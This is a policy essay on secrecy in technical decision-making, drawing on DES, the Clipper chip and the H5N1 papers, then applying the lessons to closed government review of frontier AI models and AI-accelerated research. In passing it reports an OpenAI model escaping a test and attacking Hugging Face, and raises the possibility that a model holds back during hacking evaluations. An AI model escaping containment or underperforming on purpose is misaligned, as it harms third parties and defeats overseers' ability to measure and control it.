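Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, finally gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). By 1974 the team knew about an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way. Both messages in a pair are mixed with the same key, so the key cancels out of the difference between them as they enter an S-box. A badly chosen S-box turns that input difference into a particular output difference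 much more often than chance would. The attacker can work out the key by following likely differences through the rounds for an enormous number of message pairs.

IBM wrote rules for the S-boxes to defeat this. For example, 32 pairs of inputs share any given difference, and no more than eight of them could produce the same output difference. An attacker therefore had at most about a one in four chance of predicting the output difference at each S-box where the messages differed, and other rules forced the difference through many S-boxes. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, later rediscovered the method and applied it to the full DES. They needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, far too many for a practical attack.

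After talks with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules for DES private because they would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, an attack that worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith concluded that the secrecy hid strengths in the algorithm and no weaknesses. He had helped design DES, so he was hardly neutral, but anyone can check the published S-boxes against the rules he disclosed. A Stanford team had already worked out several of those rules in 1976 by studying the S-boxes.

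Coppersmith did not explain the length of the key, which outsiders had better reason to suspect. The NSA had tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so losing eight bits made a brute-force search 256 times faster. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for under $250,000 that took less than three days. The NSA had thus strengthened DES against the secret attack but left it vulnerable to anyone who could afford a big enough computer.

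Outsiders could argue about the key because its length was public. They wasted much more effort on the S-boxes, which were sound but drew suspicion because the reasons for their design were withheld. Open research also led to another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needed less data and which the designers had not fully prepared for. The Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui found it in the early 1990s. Coppersmith recalled that IBM's criteria did not include the rule that would have made the cipher more resistant to it, though he still considered Matsui's attack harder than trying every key.

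Because of the secrecy, the NSA had about 16 years before anyone outside published differential cryptanalysis. This was valuable to an agency that broke foreign codes. It did little harm to ordinary users of DES, but more to people who relied on other ciphers. The Japanese telephone company NTT published the FEAL cipher, and researchers broke versions of it with early forms of the same attack. The method's existence was what Pozen would call a deep secret, so civilian designers could not know that they needed to defend against it.

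### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. The government feared that criminals would use it, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, and in April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip. It would give the public stronger encryption while still letting the police decrypt calls. The chip used a new classified cipher called Skipjack, with an 80-bit key. Before each call it sent a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), a block of data that contained the key for that call in encrypted form. Two agencies would each hold half of the information needed to decrypt that key, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could ask them to combine the halves.

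Cryptographers objected that nobody should trust a secret cipher from the NSA, so the president offered outside experts access to it. They were to publish their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. NIST invited eleven people, who would have to accept security clearances, and six declined. The five who accepted included Tuchman, who by then worked at another company, and an employee of AT&T, which was building the first Clipper telephone.

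In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (1993), Brickell, Denning and colleagues estimated that it would take 36 years for a brute-force attack on the Skipjack cipher to become as cheap as one on DES was in 1993, and they saw no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Their review took about six weeks, including two three-day meetings. They acknowledged that a study on the NSA's scale would have taken many years, so they mostly reviewed the agency's own evaluation and added a few tests, some run on an NSA supercomputer.

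Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in another part of the system. The NSA had given him a card containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he learned. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), he recalled asking how the chip stopped people from using Skipjack without a valid LEAF. He didn't know the cipher or the exact structure of the LEAF, so he fed the card altered versions to see which ones it would reject. It rejected almost all of them, even a LEAF with a single bit changed.

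But the receiving chip could not check whether a LEAF contained the right key, because only the government could unlock that part. It relied on a checksum of only 16 bits, a number calculated from the other data to catch errors. A user could try random LEAFs until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts. The other chip would then accept the call, and the police would find nothing useful in the LEAF.

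The panel's report did not contain this because the White House had asked outsiders to assess the algorithm. The panel therefore tested whether an eavesdropper could read a message, while Blaze asked whether a user could keep the government from reading one. The five reviewers knew that the cipher was only part of the system. NSA staff briefed them on the LEAF, which they planned to cover in a later report, but parts of the system were still being designed. In its interim report, the panel gave the administration a favourable verdict on the cipher, the component least likely to fail.

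Blaze's discovery also weakened an official reason for secrecy. Brickell and colleagues had accepted that Skipjack must stay classified partly because anyone who knew it could build a device that worked with real Clipper chips but sent no usable LEAF. Blaze showed that users could get the same result with a real chip and no secret information.

Blaze's paper reached the front page of the New York Times after somebody leaked it. The government replied in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the technique did not expose anyone's messages, and that a search of up to 28 minutes was too slow for a telephone call. It also said its researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the feature. In an excerpt quoted by *A history of backdoors* (2015), Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, complained that the press had distorted the story,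 because Blaze never questioned the security that the chip gave its users. Both were right that the paper did not undermine users' security. But if the designers had known of the weakness, they had kept from the public a fact relevant to whether the scheme was worthwhile.

Blaze does not think his paper killed Clipper. The database of keys would have tempted spies, and the chip made encryption expensive just as software was making it nearly free. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes an immediate backlash from technical experts, privacy advocates and industry, well before his discovery. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* also cites legal challenges, divisions within government and companies' fears of losing foreign sales. Outsiders could make nearly all of these objections without classified information.

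The government declassified Skipjack in June 1998, and the panel's main conclusion has held up, since nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. But within a week, outside experts had a new result. In *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported that they could break a version missing only three of Skipjack's 320 XOR operations, a simple type of operation, using 512 messages of their choosing. The five reviewers had published no comparable result.

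### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections. The true death rate may be lower, because mild cases often go uncounted. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had changed the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Publishing the work could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, or help someone make one.

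Before the journals *Science* and *Nature* published the papers, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. Its members, mostly scientists, held secret-level clearances. In December 2011 all 23 recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but withhold the details needed to repeat the experiments. They judged that the possible harm from full publication exceeded the benefits, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

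Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over the journals. The journals and authors agreed anyway, although *Science* wanted a written plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also paused this type of research for 60 days and later extended the pause to about a year.

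No plan for sharing the details emerged. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The authors presented unpublished data there and then revised their papers. The US government reconvened the board on 29 and 30 March for a closed session that included a classified briefing. This time the members unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections.

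The majority gave its reasons in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not immediately help an attacker. New evidence also suggested that the papers could improve the monitoring of wild viruses. The majority also thought the United States would damage international cooperation if other countries believed it was withholding public health information. The minority thought Fouchier's data showed that his altered viruses spread through the air and were still about as dangerous as the original strain. They also thought existing monitoring systems could not make quick use of the findings.

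Practical problems mattered too. In *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012), board member Ken Berns said that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency would run one. The compromise the board had recommended in December depended on a system nobody had built. Health ministries and the agencies that would have had to run it could have pointed this out at the start.

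Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted no, thought officials had set up the March meeting to produce a reversal. In a leaked letter, reported in CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he complained that the technical experts did similar research themselves and had a stake in the result. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard because it did not cover careless scientists or eco-terrorists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which organised the meeting, denied slanting the agenda. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), NIH official Amy Patterson replied that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda and that many members had found the briefing "thorough and helpful". Osterholm directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News, but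 the outlet reported both sides.

Readers could check some of these claims, because the experts' published work showed whether they had a stake and the board had published its votes and reasons. But Patterson was not allowed to discuss the content of the briefing, so outsiders could not tell which description of it was accurate.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Secrecy had kept most of the details out of print for about five months, during which scientists abroad supplied data that changed the majority's view. Officials also learned to review risky research earlier. Under a policy introduced in March 2012, the government reviews it when deciding whether to fund it, before anyone has results to hide. The policy covers 15 dangerous agents and toxins, but Epstein notes that neither it nor its successors apply to privately funded work.

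### What the cases have in common

Insiders were usually good at the technical questions they chose to examine. The NSA and IBM made sound S-boxes, the five reviewers were right about Skipjack, and Oppenheimer's committee made a reasonable forecast about a weapon nobody yet knew how to build. These successes suggest that closed groups don't inevitably make technical mistakes.

The closed groups did worse on questions that nobody had given them or that depended on other people's interests. There was no public debate when three officials considered a weapon for destroying cities. The NSA and IBM decided how short an encryption key could be and still be safe for banks. The Clipper panel reported on the cipher, although the public dispute was about the whole system. The NSABB designed a compromise without involving the people who would have had to carry it out. More secret information would not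 have solved any of these problems.

Outsiders also needed surprisingly little of the information the government was hiding. Blaze never saw the Skipjack algorithm, and critics of DES could object to its short key without knowing IBM's design rules. The General Advisory Committee had outlined a public statement on the Super that would have kept the sensitive physics secret. H5N1 is a partial exception, because the scientists in Geneva did need unpublished data, but they could see it without it being made public.

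In two of the cases, secrecy put dissenters at a disadvantage. Bethe could not publish his best evidence, and people outside the board learned of Osterholm's objections only from a leak. Secrecy can also hide deep divisions within a group. In 1950 the public had no way of knowing that the government's scientific advisers had opposed the president's decision.

The strongest evidence for secrecy comes from DES. The NSA kept a valuable method secret for years without making the standard's users less safe, because the designers had already protected them. This argument for secrecy holds only if the people keeping the secret fix the weakness for everyone who relies on the system. With DES, the public could not confirm that they had done so until long afterwards.

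### Where the parallels with AI fail

The hydrogen bomb is the case least similar to frontier AI. The government owned the laboratory, paid for the work and could bring most of the people who understood it into the secret program. The weapon had no civilian use, so a secret decision did not take a product away from anyone. By contrast, private companies develop frontier models, and hospitals, banks and ordinary people use them.

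DES was a fixed algorithm, and outsiders spent two decades studying the same eight tables. AI companies replace their models within months, so an explanation like Coppersmith's, 17 years after a decision, would be useful mainly to historians. Clipper resembles the classified NSA tests more closely than DES does, because the agency controlled what evidence outsiders could examine. But anyone with a card could repeat Blaze's search and get a clear answer. Tests of AI models give less certain results, as METR's wide range for Mythos Preview showed, so one outsider with access to a model may be unable to settle a dispute.

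The NSABB and the August framework both relied on journals or companies to cooperate voluntarily. But nobody can recall a published paper or published weights, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5. Mistakenly releasing a model that its developer can switch off does less lasting damage, so the case for keeping the release decision secret is weaker.

### The cases nobody can study

All four cases are well documented because the secrets eventually came out, and some are famous because the secrecy caused a scandal. Cases where secrecy worked are much harder to find. If an attack never happened because nobody learned how to carry it out, there may be no document to prove it. Studies of well-known cases are therefore likely to make secrecy look worse than it is.

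Closed files can also bias the record in favour of secrecy, because they hide bad decisions that would count against it. Officials have little reason to publicise their own mistakes. Nobody knows whether the closed files contain more good decisions or more bad ones.

DES shows that the verdict on a secret decision can depend on which facts happen to become public. If Biham and Shamir had not rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, IBM would probably have kept its design rules private in 1994, and people would still cite the S-boxes as a likely trap door. The cases therefore show how closed decisions can go wrong or right, but not how often each happens. Historians would get a fairer sample from files that agencies open on a fixed date, whatever they contain, than from files that become public through a leak, a lawsuit or an old dispute.

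## What is lost when outside AI experts are excluded?

Estimating what is lost by excluding outside experts requires asking how their absence could lead officials to a worse decision, and whether experiments or recent events support each explanation.

The people left out are mostly independent researchers. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the firms allowed to read the August framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), researchers, policymakers, allied governments and other companies would have to guess how the administration planned to carry it out. How much is lost by excluding these people depends on what they would add to a group that already knows a great deal.

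### Errors that nobody notices

Suppose the NSA's test of a model has a flaw, such as a time limit too short for the model to finish a long attack. Five cleared reviewers check the test, and each has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one notices it is about 83%.

Fifty outsiders who know less about the test might each have only a 0.05 chance of catching the flaw. The chance that all fifty miss it is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 0.08. If they join the five reviewers, the chance that everyone misses it falls from 0.17 to 0.17 × 0.08, or about 0.013. Out of a hundred such flaws, the five reviewers alone would miss about 17, and all 55 people would miss about one.

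These numbers are invented, and the result assumes that people make independent mistakes and that outsiders can examine the model. The table shows what happens when either assumption fails. In the last two rows, each person's average chance of catching a flaw stays the same, but a whole group is blind to some of the flaws.

| Assumption | Five reviewers alone | Reviewers and fifty outsiders |
|---|---|---|
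| Everyone works independently | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Outsiders cannot use the model, so each one's chance falls to 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Outsiders all rely on similar public tests, so fifty are worth only five | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Neither group can see a fifth of the flaws | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Only the reviewers cannot see a fifth of the flaws | 0.72 | 0.98 |

Outside experts add more when the internal reviewers all tend to miss the same problems, unless the outsiders tend to miss those problems too. Fifty outsiders with the same training as the reviewers would therefore add much less than fifty with different training.

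People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent mistakes would explain. NSA reviewers probably have more in common than those students did, since they share an employer and a benchmark. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. If the standard leaves something out, nobody in the process has a separate standard to compare it with.

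Outside experts would also raise false alarms. If each of fifty outside experts had an independent 5 percent chance of objecting to a sound test, at least one would object 92 percent of the time, and the reviewers would have to spend part of a 30-day review answering the complaint.

The closest real example is the June order against Fable 5. An outside evaluator who had Amazon's report could have compared Fable 5 with other models before the order was issued, as Anthropic did afterwards. But CAISI, which is part of the government, could have made the same comparison, so if the order was a mistake, haste may explain it just as well as secrecy.

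### Options that nobody suggests

Excluding outside experts can mean missing better plans, which a reviewer checking a plan for mistakes may not notice. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, made this argument in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He described society as an "information processing system" in which many people work in parallel on how to handle each new level of AI. When officials centralise the work and make it private, he argued, it becomes "much more brittle" because a few busy people have to improvise.

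Ball thought 20 people were building the new regime, 15 of them without much background in AI. He gave no source for these figures, so they are best treated as a well-connected person's impression. He did not blame the officials, but thought they were repeating a debate Washington had already had in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was new, without knowing what the AI policy community had learned since.

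Outside specialists found several gaps in the June order by reading it. Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* points out that developers will struggle to make a model that cannot hack but still sells, and that other models may soon match whatever the government holds back. An expert quoted in Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* objects that the order treats AI security as a domestic problem. It sets up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws but no built-in way to share it with allies, although the other Five Eyes countries are developing tests that are often more rigorous. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that the order does not address privacy, even though the NSA may get early access to systems trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary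 citizens.

Officials may have considered and rejected all of this, and the order would not show it. But outsiders could raise these objections only because the White House published the order. They cannot raise objections to the framework, which is where any solution to these problems would have to be.

Outsiders can still suggest options without reading secret documents, as Ball and Kevin Frazier did in May when they proposed a CAISI review. Excluding outsiders does more harm later, when officials are choosing between detailed versions of a plan and outsiders don't know what those versions are.

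### Pressure to agree

Ashley Deeks, a former National Security Council lawyer, wrote in Just Security that secrecy can encourage "sloppiness, group think, and other confounding habits", and that people with different missions and perspectives help to counter these biases. She did not test this claim, but psychologists have studied parts of it for decades.

In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People who almost never made a mistake when alone went along with the actors about 37 percent of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, errors fell by about three quarters. This effect was found on a task with an obvious answer, which a model evaluation usually lacks.

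In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus ran experiments closer to a policy meeting, in which groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 percent of the groups chose the best candidate. When each member saw only some of that candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter did, although the group together still had all the information. Members mostly discussed what they all already knew. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than fully informed groups.

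Classification divides information in this way. NSA analysts know which foreign networks are vulnerable and what adversaries are trying, while outside evaluators know how models behave under many kinds of tests. The students could have told each other everything, but the law forbids the analysts to tell outside evaluators what they know.

Disagreement helps groups make better decisions even when the dissenter is wrong. In a 2006 experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates and divided the information among the members. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started out disagreeing did significantly better, even if no member had preferred the best candidate, because they discussed the choice more intensively. They did better still if one member had been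 right from the start.

These participants were mostly students whose decisions had no consequences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to career officials. Security agencies also have plenty of internal disagreement, as the "knife fight" over model testing showed. Assigning someone to argue the other side seems to be a weak substitute for real disagreement. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed prompted more original thinking than people told to play devil's advocate.

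### The double black box

Deeks's main argument is about two kinds of opacity, which she calls a "double black box". The outer box is national security decision-making, which is hard to see into because so much of it is classified, Congress has few expert staff and courts defer to the executive. The inner box is the AI system, whose own programmers generally cannot tell how it reached a result.

Deeks wrote about agencies that use AI in their own work, for example to find possible targets in thousands of hours of drone footage. If an agency acts on a bad recommendation, overseers may not learn of the decision, and the official who made it may not understand the recommendation. This makes it harder to establish whether the agency obeyed the law, whether its policy was good and who was at fault. Deeks does not assume that officials are incompetent or acting in bad faith. Guariglia (2026), in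 *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, similarly argues on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation that secrecy keeps the public and lawmakers from learning when AI models make mistakes.

The argument applies less closely to reviews of frontier models, because the reviewers measure a model rather than act on its advice. But they still face the inner box, the difficulty of knowing why a model behaves as it does. If a model fails to break into a simulated network, they may not know whether it lacked the skill, whether it held back or whether they set it up badly. They have to ask the developer, which knows how it trained the model.

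A closed process makes officials more dependent on what companies tell them. OpenAI's own experts answered the government's questions about GPT-5.6, and officials learned of the progress on code-breaking mathematics from the companies making it. The companies may have been honest in both cases, but they had products to sell and chose what to emphasise.

Outside experts can give a second account of an incident. After an OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined what had gone wrong. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, says in his August essay *Locked Down* that many safety researchers would have felt much worse if an "underequipped and overconfident intelligence agency" had done the examination instead.

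Officials have some protection against companies that mislead them, because they can test models themselves and lying to a federal agency is a crime. But that law does not require a company to run the test most likely to embarrass it. Deeks also counts technology companies, along with allies and the states, among the possible checks on the government, because agencies need the companies' information and infrastructure. Anthropic acted as a check in June by telling the public about Lutnick's order within hours. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill for its next release has less reason to speak up.

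### An advantage for firms that know the rules

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations about the framework. On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish it. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they warned that sharing the rules with only the largest companies could distort the market and help those companies capture their regulator. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts.

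A company that has read the framework can plan its launch around the review and prepare the documents and safeguards that testers will ask about. Otherwise it may discover late that it needs another month. That delay is expensive because developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, as Ball explains in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026).

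In the 2025 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht warned that leading developers could gain a longer-lasting advantage by using close ties to the government and expensive security facilities as a "moat" that newer firms could not cross.

The framework puts its main burden on the biggest firms. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. This probably means models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while those from SpaceX and Meta might not be covered. American open-weight models, including Nvidia's, are exempt. A smaller firm could therefore release a model while a larger competitor waited for the NSA.

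The exemption addresses much of the coalition's complaint about open-source developers, but only if those developers can rely on it. They know about it from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and they cannot read its wording or learn when it might end. Ramkumar's sources also expected companies and the White House to disagree about what counts as state of the art. A small developer of closed models nearing that level has the most to lose, because it may need the review soon and has no text to plan from. The coalition's letter does not name any firm that has lost business this way, so the advantage to established companies remains a reasonable prediction rather than a measured effect.

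### Public trust

The coalition also predicted that a confidential framework would erode trust in the government's oversight of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation compared AI companies to banks in its statement on the decision to withhold the framework, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. Outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation, the group argued, and savers need to know that somebody holds their bank to strong standards.

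CAISI's public reports used to give people who doubted an AI company's claims an unclassified government assessment of them. Officials told CAISI to pause the reports while they put the June order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The evidence that openness increases trust is weaker than the coalition suggests. In experiments published in 2013, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues gave people in the Netherlands and South Korea different amounts of information about government decisions. Transparency had little effect on trust and sometimes reduced it. People who learn how an agency works may find more to dislike. These results weaken the argument that openness builds trust, but secrecy does not fix the underlying problem if an agency would lose support once people understood its work.

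Foreign customers' trust may have suffered more visibly. Ball recalled that people abroad, especially in Europe, had often told him they feared Americans would switch off the models if they got angry. He used to reassure them, but the export controls on Fable 5 confirmed their fear. Publishing the rules would have let customers judge how likely a shutoff was, though the government would still have had the power to impose one.

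### How classification protects the agencies that hold the information

Leicht thinks exclusion gets worse over time. Once officials classify important information about AI, the agencies that hold it can argue that only they have the knowledge, security and capacity to make the next decision. Critics who ask for their evidence don't have the clearance to see it. The agencies then make that decision and gather more secret information, which strengthens their claim the next time.

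His 2025 essay argued that the government can dismiss experts' disagreement on the grounds that they have not seen the "actual secret capabilities", and that such secrecy is very hard to undo. He argued then that a takeover of AI by the security agencies was not inevitable. By August 2026 he had concluded that it would happen and that the security risks behind it were real. He now wants to spread some of the resulting power among civilian agencies, Congress and outside organisations.

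Leicht expects the NSA's influence to grow without any formal veto. Officials will have up to four weeks to examine a model before anyone else, and they will realise that they could intervene. They might delay a release slightly by running the tests slowly or calling back on Monday instead of Friday. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from careful testing.

Ball also objects to intelligence agencies as overseers because the public might not know what exists at the frontier of AI. The government could then decide in secret which capabilities to restrict and what to do with them itself. He thinks a government monopoly on frontier AI could lead to "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, and said he would think so whoever was president. The NSA's double role makes this concern more concrete, because the agency could advise a company to withhold a capability from everyone else while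 continuing to use it for espionage. Six days after the interview appeared, Ball argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved him right to call the voluntary order a licensing regime in practice.

Agencies sometimes lose control of secret subjects. Leicht himself cites CAISI, which seemed unlikely to survive in the spring but returned to the work because its staff were good at it, and tested GPT-5.6 before the general release. The government also declassified the Skipjack cipher, though only after five years, when the Clipper chip had already failed. Leicht plausibly explains why agencies keep control of secret subjects, but he does not count the cases in which they lost it.

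### The case for a small circle

Much of the knowledge about frontier models is inside the companies, and the government consults them. Their engineers have worked with models that outsiders have never seen. Ball's career supports this argument. He is one of the best-known critics of closed AI policy, but according to the podcast's host, he was joining OpenAI partly because the leading developers know so much more than others that he could not do his best work without access.

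The NSA also has technical staff whom a civilian body as small as CAISI cannot easily match. Ball called the agency's cyber specialists excellent but criticised the secrecy around their work. Staff at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, also welcomed the order, writing that it strengthened the partnership between government and industry and began to lay institutional foundations that officials would need as AI improved.

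Adding reviewers makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw, but also that someone will leak. If each person had a 1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the probability of at least one leak would be 0.05 with five people and 0.42 with 55. For a list of unrepaired software flaws, that added risk could easily outweigh the benefit of more reviewers. Leaking the length of a review or the rules for choosing trusted partners would do little harm. Clearances do not eliminate the risk, since Edward Snowden had one when he took the NSA's files in 2013.

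Outside experts also disagree with one another, and an official with 30 days to decide needs an answer. Some safety researchers would delay the release of a model that security researchers want immediately so they can use it to fix software. Ordinary rule-making could settle such a dispute, but probably too late for that model.

Companies can capture an open process as well as a closed one. In a 2006 study of almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 federal rules, the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee reported that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business wanted, but not in the direction of other groups. Opening the framework to comment might therefore give the AI companies another way to shape it. The difference from a closed process is that the Yackees could measure business influence, because the drafts, comments and final rules were all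 public.

Access to secrets does not always give insiders better judgement. In a forecasting tournament that the intelligence agencies' research arm began in 2011, volunteers without classified information predicted world events. Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, found in 2022 that the volunteers and cleared intelligence analysts did about equally well when both groups used prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. It attributed the best volunteers' often-cited lead of about 30 percent over the analysts partly to the volunteer project's better method of combining forecasts.

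Those questions were about elections, wars and other public events, but nobody can learn from the news whether a new model can break into a power company's network. With the invented numbers above, fifty outsiders who could not use the model would raise the chance of catching a flaw only from 0.83 to 0.90. Their comments on the framework would help improve its rules, but they would also need access to the model to find mistakes in the tests.

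## Can a closed process govern AI-run research and the compute behind it?

The June order lets officials examine a model when its developer is about to share it. But AI systems do research inside the company much earlier, and the company may never release some of them. Even a thorough review tied to release can therefore miss most AI-run research.

### Models that only the staff can use

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, charts the progress of the company's models since 2023. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, three points on the charts are models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released.

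Every leading developer has unreleased models. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of anything the public could use. Engineers need that time to train a model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. Meanwhile, the company's staff use it, largely for AI research. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimate that the delay before release ranges from weeks to months.

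The America First Policy Institute calls undisclosed models a loophole in both of the government's June actions. The order lets developers ask whether a model "under development" qualifies for review, but it is unclear whether officials could then test the model, or at what stage. A review timed by counting back from release can't be scheduled for a company that releases nothing, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. The export controls named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some reports suggest that a successor finished training in late June. If so, Anthropic's foreign staff may have been free to use a stronger model than the two they were barred from using.

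Besides the timing problem, the order leaves out models that are no good at hacking. The NSA could have a model for 30 days, test it perfectly and still learn almost nothing about how much it was speeding up research, because that also depends on how many copies the company runs, how much compute they get and how much work staff hand over to them.

The America First Policy Institute proposes three remedies. Officials could interpret the existing framework as covering internal models, the president could require companies to submit them, or companies could report their best internal test scores to the agencies every month. Each would give the NSA and the Treasury more information without giving the public any.

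### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, the nonprofit that tested Mythos Preview in the spring. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

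METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

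The interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

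METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to tell readers when it did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so the redacted evidence is a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, meaning that readers know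 it exists and roughly what it is about.

METR's reasons for crediting most of the current acceleration to AI were redacted, as Ajeya Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the full version. METR published its analysis for the 1.9, so outsiders can dispute that figure, but they have to take the 80 percent largely on trust. Full publication might not have settled the matter either, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

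### A threshold that Anthropic judges for itself

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

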